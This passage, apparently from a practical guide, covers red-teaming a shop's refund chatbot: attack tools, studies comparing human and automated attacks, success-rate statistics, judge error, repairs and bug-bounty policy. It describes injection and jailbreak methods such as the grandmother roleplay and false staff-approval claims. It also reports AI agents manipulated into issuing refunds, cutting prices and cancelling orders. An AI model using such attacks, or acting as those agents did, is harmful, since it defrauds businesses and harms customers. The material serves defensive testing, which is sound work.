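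Microsoft released PyRIT, a kit for building attacks, in February 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). It reached version 1.1.0 on 4 September 2026, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*. AppSec Santa, a site about security tools, describes PyRIT's main parts. Converters rewrite a prompt, for instance in code or with look-alike characters, and PyRIT can send the result to a model, a web service or a page in a browser. Scorers judge the replies, and a memory stores the exchanges. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) lists multi-turn conversations among PyRIT's strengths.

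PyRIT leaves more to the tester, who has to choose goals and scorers that fit the product. When Microsoft released it, the company said it was "not a replacement for manual red teaming" but could show professionals where to look more closely, SecurityWeek reported. PyRIT also overlaps with garak. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* describes encoding attacks inspired by garak's, so a chatbot that passes both has not necessarily passed two independent tests.

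Promptfoo generates malicious goals based on the faults a tester wants to find. It wraps each goal in an attack, such as an injection, runs the attack, and grades the reply using fixed rules or another model. The company recommends testing the whole application, including its tools and guardrails, and says one red-team run costs anywhere from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. The same software can also send the chatbot ordinary questions, so the shop could use it to repeat its returns-policy checks.

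OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo to Strengthen AI Agent Security* (2026). Promptfoo's code repository now describes the project as part of OpenAI and still open source. Its owner therefore sells some of the models that customers use it to test. Anyone can inspect the code, but a shop choosing between OpenAI's model and a competitor's should look at which tests produced any difference between their results.

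| | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | NVIDIA | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| What it generates | Prompts from a library of known weaknesses, plus some adaptive attacks | Attacks that the tester assembles, including long conversations | Malicious aims, each wrapped in an attack |
| How it judges success | Mostly classifiers and keywords | Scorers that the tester selects | Fixed rules and model grading |
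| What it may miss | Breaches of the shop's own rules | Harms for which nobody set a goal | Harms nobody selected, and successes that the grader misreads |

### Do programs find more than people?

Mulla and colleagues at Dreadnode tried to answer this with data from Crucible, the company's website where people practise attacking AI systems. Between 16 February 2024 and 21 March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Only about 2% of the attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried.

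The researchers classified sessions as manual or automated from signs such as the number and timing of requests, with help from language models. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although on several of them only one or two users tried it. The paper reports that 5.2% of users automated, but this appears to be the share of pairings between a user and a challenge, since the paper counts 347 automated cases among about 6,600 pairings.

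This comparison can't show that automation caused the extra success. Users chose whether to write a program, and those who did were probably more skilled or more determined. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so people who lost interest after a few messages count as manual failures. The researchers recommend combining human ideas with automated search, but users who mixed the two succeeded less often (63.1%) than those who only automated (76.9%). That may be because many turned to a program only after failing a challenge by hand.

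The figures for speed are less reliable. Mulla and colleagues report that successful manual attempts were about 5.2 times faster than automated ones, but the median times they give, 1.5 and 11.6 minutes, differ nearly eightfold. They also give a typical manual time for one challenge that their table lists as unsolved by hand. People working by hand may well have been faster on easy challenges, since few would write a program for something they could solve in five minutes.

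One program needed 614 attempts to get the protected table out of the practice chatbot, and succeeded with a slightly misspelt table name. Few people would have kept trying that long by hand. On another challenge, a person got a secret in twelve attempts by presenting it as the answer to a riddle. Users did better by hand on five challenges, slightly on some and clearly on others, but few people had automated their attacks on those, so we can learn little from these results.

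Nasr and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2025. More than 500 people took part in their contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and the researchers also ran an automated search on 29 of its scenarios. In each of these scenarios, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison greatly favors the people, because it sets up to several hundred of them against a single run of a program. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

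By July 2026, a model trained to attack other models had done far better than people in at least one test. OpenAI trained the model, GPT-Red, against a group of defending models, rewarding it for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them, so each had to keep improving. OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In that contest, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and about 3% of the attempts succeeded. When OpenAI recreated the scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and people in 13%.

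OpenAI ran this test on its own model, and its announcement doesn't state how many attempts each side had. The 13% therefore doesn't contradict the 100% in the earlier contest, where one success among hundreds of people was enough. GPT-Red also worked against a real product, an AI agent from the company Andon Labs that manages a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation in which it could see the agent's tool calls, and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Similar attacks are a risk for a shop whose chatbot pays refunds.

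OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, so the shop's consultant has to use an ordinary model as the attacker and supply the goals herself. People chose the three aims for the vending machine, and a program that is excellent at getting refunds won't check whether the chatbot gives the wrong deadline for returns unless somebody tells it to. In OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, people help to identify a variety of problems, and programs then produce many more examples and attacks. The shop can divide the work in the same way. The clerks and the consultant find a weakness, and a program tries a few hundred variations on it overnight, if the director extends the authorised hours.

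### Why a list of old attacks gives false comfort

The easiest test is to download a list of attacks that once worked and send them all. But developers train models and filters on the same lists, so a chatbot can learn to refuse the familiar wording without becoming much harder to attack. Promptfoo recounts that soon after Discord launched its chatbot Clyde in March 2023, users got forbidden content out of it by asking it to play their grandmother. garak now includes a grandmother probe, but a chatbot that passes it may still fail when an attacker uses a different story.

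Nasr and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks by testing each combination of model and defence with a standard injection template, and then with a search that revised its attacks after each failure. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against two models from 2025.

| Defence | GPT-5 Mini: template | GPT-5 Mini: search | Gemini 2.5 Pro: template | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search |
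|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting, which marks the text to trust | 0% | 47% | 28% | 99% |
| PIGuard, a filter trained on known attacks | 0% | 49% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON, which looks for tool calls that the user didn't cause | 0% | 71% | 0% | 89% |

A tester with only the template would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini needed no defence and that PIGuard and MELON were perfect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The defences did make the search less successful in most cases, but PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from about 74% to 39%.

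The search received the filters' confidence scores, which most criminals wouldn't have. Nasr and colleagues defend such tests by arguing that a defence should work even against an attacker who knows how it works. On another model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without any knowledge of its design and 95% with it. The researchers advise companies to tell human testers about every defence too, so the shop should give its consultant the system prompt and the filter settings before she starts.

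Attacks also transfer badly between products. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on the model Qwen but on none of the closed commercial models in their contest. A shop that ran those 95 against one of the commercial models would see every attack fail and learn almost nothing. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), hand-written templates covered an agent's faults poorly and unevenly, because a template might suit one task and miss the next. That experiment used a small target model, but the reason also applies to a support chatbot, since no public list includes an attack on this particular shop's delivery notes.

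The organisers of public contests have responded by repeating them. Dziemian and colleagues promised quarterly updates to keep their results current, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records further rounds of the contest up to August 2026.

Training against an adaptive attacker works better than training on a list of attacks, but it has limits. An early version of GPT-Red found attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, exploiting the weakness that Ye and colleagues traced to role confusion. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Experience with image-recognition models, which Nasr and colleagues cite, suggests that such training protects mainly against the range of attacks used in it. A person or program with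 a different method could still succeed much more often.

Old attacks remain useful for checking whether a fault has come back, and Discord began to require an evaluation for every change to a prompt or workflow. But if the consultant repeats an attack after a repair and the attack fails, she should spend a few minutes rewording it and trying again before she marks the fault as fixed.

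## Counting successes, ranking faults and repairing them

The shop's consultant learns very little from one refusal. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. The same message can therefore get a refusal the first time and a refund the second, so she has to repeat each attack and count how often it works.

### How many tries a test needs

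Suppose a message gets a wrongful refund 2% of the time. A tester who tries it once will probably see it fail and report that the chatbot resisted. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance of the next, a thief who sends the message 35 times has about an even chance of getting at least one refund, and one who sends it 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

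Rates this low occur in practice. In the public injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt had exactly those chances, 100 attempts would succeed at least once 39% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and almost always against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants differed in skill and used different attacks, so these estimates are only a rough guide.

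Usually, though, the consultant has seen no successes and wants to know which success rates she can rule out. If an attack really worked 5% of the time, 60 tries in a row would all fail with probability 0.95^60, which is just under 5%. So 60 failures rule out rates above about 5% at 95% confidence, but any lower rate could still be the true one. Once there are a few dozen failures and no successes, dividing 3 by the number of failures gives a good approximation of this upper limit. The last column uses the shop's limit of 20 prompts a minute and the made-up price of 2p per exchange.

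| Tries, all failures | Highest true rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3 seconds, 2p |
| 10 | 26% | 30 seconds, 20p |
| 60 | 5% | 3 minutes, £1.20 |
| 300 | 1% | 15 minutes, £6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2½ hours, £60 |

The same arithmetic applies to honest questions. If the chatbot gives the wrong returns deadline 1% of the time, a clerk who asks 60 times has a 55% chance of getting only correct answers. If 5,000 customers then ask over a year, about 50 will get the wrong date.

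### Attackers who learn

These calculations assume that every try has the same chance of success. An attacker who reads each refusal and rewrites his message breaks that assumption. Suppose his chance starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point after each failure. Over ten tries, he has a 49% chance of at least one success, compared with 18% if it had stayed at 2%.

Nasr and colleagues measured a much larger effect. Against two defences written into the prompt, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. The limits in the table of failures therefore apply only to the attack the tester repeated, and a determined attacker will use a different one.

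Repetition can also mislead when success depends entirely on which attack is sent. If one of 50 wordings of a false refund claim always works and the other 49 never do, the average success rate is 2%. A consultant who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 2% chance of finding the fault, not the 87% the formula gives. If she sends each wording once, she is certain to find it. Her tries can also share a hidden cause of failure. If the search program never retrieves her planted comment, she learns no more from 100 failures than from one.

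Since a program can do both cheaply, she should try many wordings a few times each, then repeat the promising ones in new conversations.

### What a success rate counts

Two testers can report very different success rates for the same chatbot if one counts the share of single tries that succeed and the other counts the share of goals achieved at least once in many tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that claimed a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 responses to choose from for every goal, while the older one had only one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

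To test how much repetition alone could achieve, researchers sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat. They sampled 50 responses to each request, with the model set to choose words very randomly. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods under similar conditions, although it used a different judge.

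A supplier may tell a shop that its filter cuts successful attacks from 40% to 5%. That claim means little unless the attacker had the same number of tries, and the same chance to learn, with and without the filter. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) states such terms clearly. Its adaptive attacker gets up to ten rounds of queries and sees the defended agent's responses, while its non-adaptive attacker doesn't know the defence and uses a fixed page.

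### When the judge is wrong

The tool log shows whether an attack on refunds succeeded. For racist abuse or a misleading policy answer, the shop needs a person or a model to judge the result, and either can make mistakes.

A judge makes a false positive when it counts a failed attack as a success, and a false negative when it misses a success. Suppose the consultant makes 1,000 attempts and 20 succeed, a true rate of 2%. Her judge catches 18 of the 20 successes (90%) but also flags 49 of the 980 failures (5%). It reports 67 successes, or 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of them are false. Even a small false-positive rate can produce more false successes than real ones when attacks seldom work. False negatives matter more when attacks often work. With a true rate of 50%, a judge that catches 60% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures reports a success rate of only 31%.

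Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If α is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. They use it to show how a judge can invent a difference between two chatbots. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistake. That happens, for instance, if it catches 76% of successes and flags 16% of failures on the first chatbot, but catches 90% and flags 30% on the second. One known cause is a model with an unusual way of refusing, which a judge may mistake for compliance.

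The shop can solve the formula for the true rate. A clerk labels a few hundred replies by hand to estimate TPR and FPR, and the true rate is then (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR). For the 1,000 attempts above, that gives (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. But a small error in the estimates can change the result a lot. If the clerk had estimated FPR at 6% when it was really 5%, the result would have been 0.8%.

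Repeated tries make at least one false positive more likely. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of replies will report at least one success in 100 tries 63% of the time, even on a chatbot that never fails. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in real tests by comparing automated judges with human labels on responses from four models. One attack method, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the one whose reply the judge scores highest. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the methods, but the lowest once the researchers accounted for false positives.

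They also report that four widely used judges did little better than a coin toss. But the human labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the many plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so the judges would do better on ordinary test results. The finding still matters to a tester because her report will rely on flagged responses. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, since on some requests nearly all of them agreed and were wrong. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. At the shop, a person should read every flagged reply that the report relies on, and a random sample of the unflagged ones to find what the judge missed.

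A count of successful attacks is misleading if the test requests are badly chosen, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that a jailbreak study had listed as political activities forbidden by OpenAI. They found that answering one would clearly have broken the policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

### Security and usefulness

A chatbot that refuses every message is secure and useless, so a success rate for attacks tells only half of what the shop needs to know. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, score both halves. They work at Lakera, the security company behind Gandalf, a game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. Their measures use sessions, meaning everything that one person sends in one sitting:

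- The attacker failure rate, Q, is the share of attackers' sessions that end without a successful attack.
- The session completion rate, R, is the share of honest users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing.
- Developer utility, V, combines them as V = (1 − λ)Q + λR. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher λ gives more importance to honest users.

Suppose the shop is choosing between two invented filters.

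| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Q, attackers who fail | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| R, honest sessions without a block | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| V at λ = 0.5 | 0.935 | 0.910 |
| V at λ = 0.2 | 0.914 | 0.946 |

Filter A scores higher at λ = 0.5, and filter B scores higher at λ = 0.2. Their scores are equal when λ is about 0.37, the solution to 0.90 + 0.07λ = 0.97 − 0.12λ.

The formula doesn't determine λ, but the shop can use the numbers of attackers and customers to help choose it. If one session in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 sessions include 100 attacks. Filter B stops seven more of them than filter A but interrupts about 12,000 more honest customers, or roughly 1,700 for every extra attack stopped. That is far too many interruptions for a chatbot that can lose £50 at a time, though a bank whose chatbot can empty a savings account might accept them.

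R also depends on how long people talk and what they say. A filter that wrongly blocks 2% of honest messages leaves 98% of one-message sessions untouched, but only 82% of ten-message ones. Pfister and colleagues tested a simple check for forbidden words on GPT-4o mini. It wrongly blocked 2.4% of a varied set of ordinary requests and 23.7% of a set they had written to resemble attacks, such as a request for tips on protecting a password. The second set had only 60 requests, so the true figure could be about 14% to 37%. A shop's honest customers constantly ask for refunds, and so do thieves, so the shop should measure R with its own customers' typical questions.

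Combining defences involves the same trade-off. Pfister and colleagues tested three defences together. With λ = 0.5, they got a V of 0.75 by blocking a message if any of the three flagged it, and 0.57 by blocking it only if all three did. A rule of intermediate strictness did best, at 0.79. With λ = 0.75, requiring all three flags scored higher than requiring only one.

R does not measure all the harm a defence does to users, because a defence can make answers worse without blocking any. Pfister and colleagues compared a model's answers before and after they added defensive instructions to its system prompt. On GPT-4, one short instruction left the median answer at 98% of its original length, while a long, detailed set cut it to 85% and changed the content more. The long set wrongly blocked only 0.2% of ordinary requests, so R would have shown almost no harm to users.

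Length is a crude sign of quality, and some customers would welcome a shorter reply. The shop needs to know what information was lost. If the answer on returns still gives the deadline but no longer gives the address, customers will send kettles to the wrong place. A clerk can check for such losses by comparing answers to the same 20 questions before and after each new defence.

### Which fault to fix first

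Pfister and colleagues treat all successful attacks as equally severe, but suggest that others weigh them by severity and likelihood. The shop has to do this because it can't repair everything at once.

Severity is harder to judge for a chatbot than for ordinary software. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) note that a traditional security flaw is usually reproducible and easy to explain. When a prompt produces harmful text, a tester may not know how often it will do so again, why it worked or whether others will agree that the text is harmful. Repeating the prompt helps to estimate the frequency. When Microsoft's red team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. A written definition of each harm helps people to agree, but the reason an attack worked often remains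 unknown.

Here is how the shop might rate four invented findings.

| Finding | Result in testing | Harm from each success | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order lookup returns any customer's record | 10 of 10 | A stranger learns a name and address | Critical |
| A false claim of staff approval gets a £120 refund | 15 of 250 | The shop loses money, and the thief can repeat it | Critical |
| The chatbot gives a wrong returns deadline | 3 of 60 | A customer relies on it and the shop may have to pay | High |
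| The chatbot recites its system prompt | 20 of 50 | Little, because the prompt contains no secrets | Low |

By success rate alone, the system prompt fault would rank above the wrong refund deadline. The deadline fault rates high partly because customers run into it without trying. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to get it.

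A fault's rating is useful only if it sets a deadline for the repair. At the shop, a critical fault stops the launch, in line with the plan's rule that a single refund above £50 is enough to stop it. The owner must repair a fault rated high before launch and one rated low when time allows.

### One fault from report to repair

The refund finding began on 10 November, when the consultant logged in as a test customer, asked for a refund on a £120 coffee machine that had arrived intact, and added that a member of staff had approved it. In 50 new conversations, the dummy payment tool logged three requests for £120. Without the claim of approval it logged none in 50, but chance could easily produce a gap that small. She therefore ran 250 conversations of each kind, and the tool logged 15 requests with the claim and none without it. The claim almost certainly caused the difference.

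She reports the counts and attaches the records she saved during the test. She also notes that the chatbot broke two rules by refunding more than £50 and by refunding goods that were neither damaged nor missing. If a programmer repaired only the first fault, the thief could still claim £50 for an intact kettle.

The head of web development owns the repair, with help from the head of customer service on the system prompt. They consider several options.

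| Repair | What it depends on | What a successful injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore claims of staff approval | The model following the instruction | Everything it could do before, though probably less often |
| Filter out messages that claim approval | The filter recognising the wording | Everything, with other wording |
| Make the refund function reject amounts above £50 | Ordinary code | Take up to £50 at a time |
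| Make the function check earlier refunds on the order | Ordinary code | Take up to £50 once per order |
| Pay only if a clerk has recorded an approval | Ordinary code and an attentive clerk | Send the clerk a false request |
| Cap automatic refunds for the whole shop at £500 a day | Ordinary code | Use up the cap |

The first two repairs rely on a model or a filter behaving well. The others remove the chatbot's ability to do harm, whatever text it generates. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre prefers the second approach, and passes on a principle from an online discussion that when a model processes somebody's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. If customers can only request refunds on the shop's website, a chatbot reading a customer's message should also only be able to file a request, which code or a clerk then decides.

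Taken strictly, this would end instant refunds, which are much of the reason for having the chatbot, so the shop compromises. Code automatically pays claims of up to £50, once per order and within the daily cap, and everything else goes to a clerk. Code still can't tell whether a £32 kettle arrived broken, so a customer who lies about it may get a refund, but he could also have told a clerk the same lie by phone.

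The shop also adds the sentence to the system prompt, because the payment code can't stop the model from writing that £120 is on its way. A customer who relies on that promise could have a claim like Moffatt's against Air Canada. A more reliable repair is to let the shop's software write the confirmation from the payment company's result.

Microsoft's red team describes a similar pair of repairs in ordinary software. A video-processing service used an outdated component with a known flaw, which let an attacker reach the company's internal systems by uploading a crafted file. The engineers updated the component to remove the flaw, and they also cut the component off from the network to limit the damage from any later flaw.

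### Testing the repair

On 30 November, the consultant tests the refund function directly. She requests £50.00, £50.01, a negative amount and two refunds of £30 on one order. She needs to run each test only once because this code gives the same result every time.

Any repair that depends on the model needs many more tries. The original attack worked 6% of the time. If the new sentence in the system prompt did nothing, 20 repeats of the attack would still all fail 29% of the time (0.94^20), and the shop would mark a useless repair as a success. She needs 49 failed attacks in a row to bring that risk below 5%, and 300 to show that this wording of the attack now succeeds less than about 1% of the time. Then she rewords the attack and uses a program to search for variations.

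She must also check that honest customers can still get refunds. She claims for a broken £32 kettle, asks the usual policy questions and compares the answers with her earlier results. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks, and recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which they call break-fix cycles. For example, a prankster could use up the £500 daily cap early in the morning and stop everyone else's automatic refunds for the day. The shop can reduce that risk by adding a smaller limit for each customer.

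Once the repair holds, the attack becomes a regression test, which the shop's software runs after every change to check whether the fault has returned. The test stores the invented order, the original message and a dozen variations, along with the condition for passing. The test for the refund limit passes only if no request above £50 reaches the payment tool.

That rule would not work for the returns deadline. Suppose the shop has decided to accept wrong answers 1% of the time, and the test asks 300 questions. A chatbot that exactly meets this standard will give at least one wrong answer in 95% of runs, and the staff will soon learn to ignore the failures. If the test instead fails only at eight or more wrong answers, a chatbot with a 1% error rate will fail about one run in 100, while one that has slipped to 5% will fail about 98 in 100.

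### The risk that remains

Even if every repeat test passes, the shop can't claim that its chatbot is safe from prompt injection. David C says that some risk will remain after any product or repair. He advises buyers to beware of suppliers who claim to stop prompt injection, and to look for those who understand how they reduce it. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

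Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft reach the same view for a different reason. They cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will produce it. Training makes such prompts harder to find but doesn't remove them. The practical aim is therefore to make an attack cost more than it earns. After the repairs, a thief at the shop needs a separate order for every £50, and each order records his name and address.

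They hope prompt injection will eventually become like the buffer overflow, an old software flaw that layers of protection have largely contained. David C fears things may get worse first. SQL injection had a real cure, but breaches continued for a decade before most websites used it.

Monitoring makes up for some of what testing misses. An attacker usually has to refine his attack, so David C recommends watching for failed tool calls. A clerk should review any conversation that produces five rejected refund requests in ten minutes. The shop could also end a session automatically. In a simulation by Pfister and colleagues, cutting players off after three blocked messages stopped 75% of the successful attacks that their individual checks had missed. A thief can open a new session, however, so the shop should count blocks by account. An honest customer who is blocked three times also needs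 a way to reach a person.

A clean result also depends on who ran the attacks. The Beam model's developers had an outside firm test it with an automated attacker. *Beam Model Technical Report* advises caution when comparing models, because the firm had trained that attacker against Claude models. An attacker trained against one model may do worse on another for reasons unrelated to safety. The shop's consultant has habits too, so a second tester might quickly find faults that she missed in four days.

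Her final report should therefore state exactly what she tested. For the refund attack, it could record that the original wording failed 300 times out of 300 on 30 November, on a named version of the chatbot, and that none of the 800 further messages she tried got more than £50. The director who approves the launch also needs a figure that doesn't depend on which attacks the testers thought of. The daily cap provides one, because if the payment code works, the chatbot can't pay out more than £500 a day in wrongful refunds.

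## Outside testers: bounties, safe harbours and uninvited testing

The shop chose its consultant, signed her authorisation and will read her report before anybody else does. After launch, people the shop has never met may also find flaws in the chatbot. A researcher may send it a few odd messages out of curiosity, or a customer may mistype an order number and see a stranger's address. They are more likely to tell the shop if they can find somebody to contact and expect thanks rather than a legal threat.

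### Contract, programme or no invitation

Outsiders come to test a chatbot in three ways. One is under a contract, where the company picks the testers and sets the scope, as the shop did. OpenAI, for example, vets a network of outside researchers and commissions them for particular jobs. Some work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

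A company can also publish standing terms that let anyone test within limits and report what they find. Bug bounties and vulnerability disclosure programmes both work this way, but only bounties pay for reports. Anyone who tests without a contract or published terms is testing uninvited.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 companies that build AI products accept reports of faults. They found that 40% ran a bounty, 16% ran a disclosure programme without rewards, and 8% gave only a contact address. The other 36% had no public way to report a fault. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI faults. The sample left out businesses that only put a chatbot on their website, so it doesn't show how many of those have a reporting channel.

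### What the AI companies pay for

Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each kind of AI fault.

| Fault | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that the user shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions that the user has no right to take | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
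| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly pay bounties for faults that an engineer can reproduce and repair. Google said it rejected jailbreak reports because jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. By these standards, reporting that a chatbot gave the wrong deadline for returns would seldom earn a reward, although Air Canada lost a court case over a similar mistake.

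OpenAI runs a security bounty for conventional flaws and a Safety Bug Bounty for risks of abuse that fall outside the usual definition of a security flaw. For the safety bounty, OpenAI lists indirect injection attacks, in which an outsider's text hijacks someone else's AI agent, provided they work reliably. SecurityWeek also lists harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and weaknesses in account integrity. Jailbreaks that only produce rude language don't count, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top reward as $7,500.

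Yet OpenAI has offered a larger reward for one kind of jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer all five of OpenAI's biological safety questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI chose the participants from those who applied. A jailbreak that works on every dangerous question shows that a whole safeguard has failed, which is much more useful for the company to learn than that the model can be made to give a rude reply.

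The other three companies' terms, as Piao and colleagues found them in 2025, also differ:

- Google sends many reports of misuse to a separate Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program. It treats theft of a model's architecture or weights as a serious fault, because these are valuable intellectual property.
- Microsoft publishes a severity table for AI faults. It accepts, for example, inputs that reliably produce a highly unexpected output. It had revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the study, mostly to change how it sets rewards.
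- Anthropic invites reports of any safety concern about its Claude models. Because its usage policy restricts jailbreaks, an outsider who wants to try them has to join one of its programmes or ask first.

Only 33 of the bounty programmes in the study published what they paid for AI faults. Twenty used the same price scale as for other faults, nine paid more than for most ordinary faults of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI fault than for its most serious ordinary fault. Researchers therefore have good reason to look for ordinary faults such as missing access checks, even in a chatbot. *Meta fixes bug that could leak users' AI prompts and generated content* (Dissent, 2025) relays a TechCrunch report that Meta paid Sandeep Hodkasia $10,000 for a flaw that let users of its chatbot read other people's prompts and answers. He reported it privately on 26 December 2024,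 and Meta deployed a fix on 24 January.

### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is an organisation's promise not to act against people who test its systems in good faith within stated terms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined what seven developers promised: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None fully protected independent research. The safe harbours that existed mostly covered traditional security problems, such as getting into someone's account, and left out jailbreaks and harmful output. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide on their own whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

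Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works, and he lost hundreds of dollars in fees. They kept most of the other cases anonymous, so outsiders can't check them. They also acknowledge that their evidence comes from people who went ahead with such research and misses anyone deterred by the risk. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, describe the situation as an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws.

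"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and would waive any terms of service that forbid the research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would restore any that it suspended by mistake. Universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance, or an independent body could hear appeals afterwards. In return, researchers would stay within scope, report faults promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days.

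After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by members of the same group, still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. Separately, Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included some kind of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. However, a policy with such a clause can still exclude jailbreaks.

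The group's 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, extends the proposal to what happens after someone finds a flaw. It calls for standard report forms, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a way to pass a report on to every company the flaw affects. The last of these matters to a shop that rents its model, because if a researcher finds a flaw in that model through the shop's chatbot, thousands of other products may share it, and the shop has no way to tell their owners.

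### Three objections

One worry is that criminals will call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects conduct, whoever the person is, and that a court can examine the conduct afterwards. A thief who has kept the money can't show that he followed the rules. This answer works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a company has to decide while the messages are still arriving, and a researcher's jailbreak looks like a criminal's. If somebody gets instructions for making a weapon, a review a month later comes too late. For such topics, approval in advance makes more sense, even though it excludes people without a university behind them.

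Another objection is that testers may see other people's data. Under the proposed rules, researchers must stop as soon as they meet someone else's data, report it at once and delete their copies. That limits the damage, but a stranger has still read the data. The objection is weak when a researcher coaxes a model into writing abuse in her own session, which exposes nobody, but stronger when she tries out order numbers on a live shop, where every guess may expose a customer. Longpre and colleagues are mainly concerned with testing models, where their case is strongest, but the bounties mostly reward finding data leaks, which can put other people's privacy at risk.

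Finally, publishing an attack lets other people copy it. A 90-day delay is enough if the company can repair the fault in that time, as it might with a broken access check. A jailbreak may still work after that, in which case researchers can publish the kind of weakness and how often the attack works, but withhold the exact wording. Permanent secrecy would also be risky, because customers couldn't judge a product if its maker suppressed every finding, and criminals might discover the same attack on their own.

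### Can a company license its own critics?

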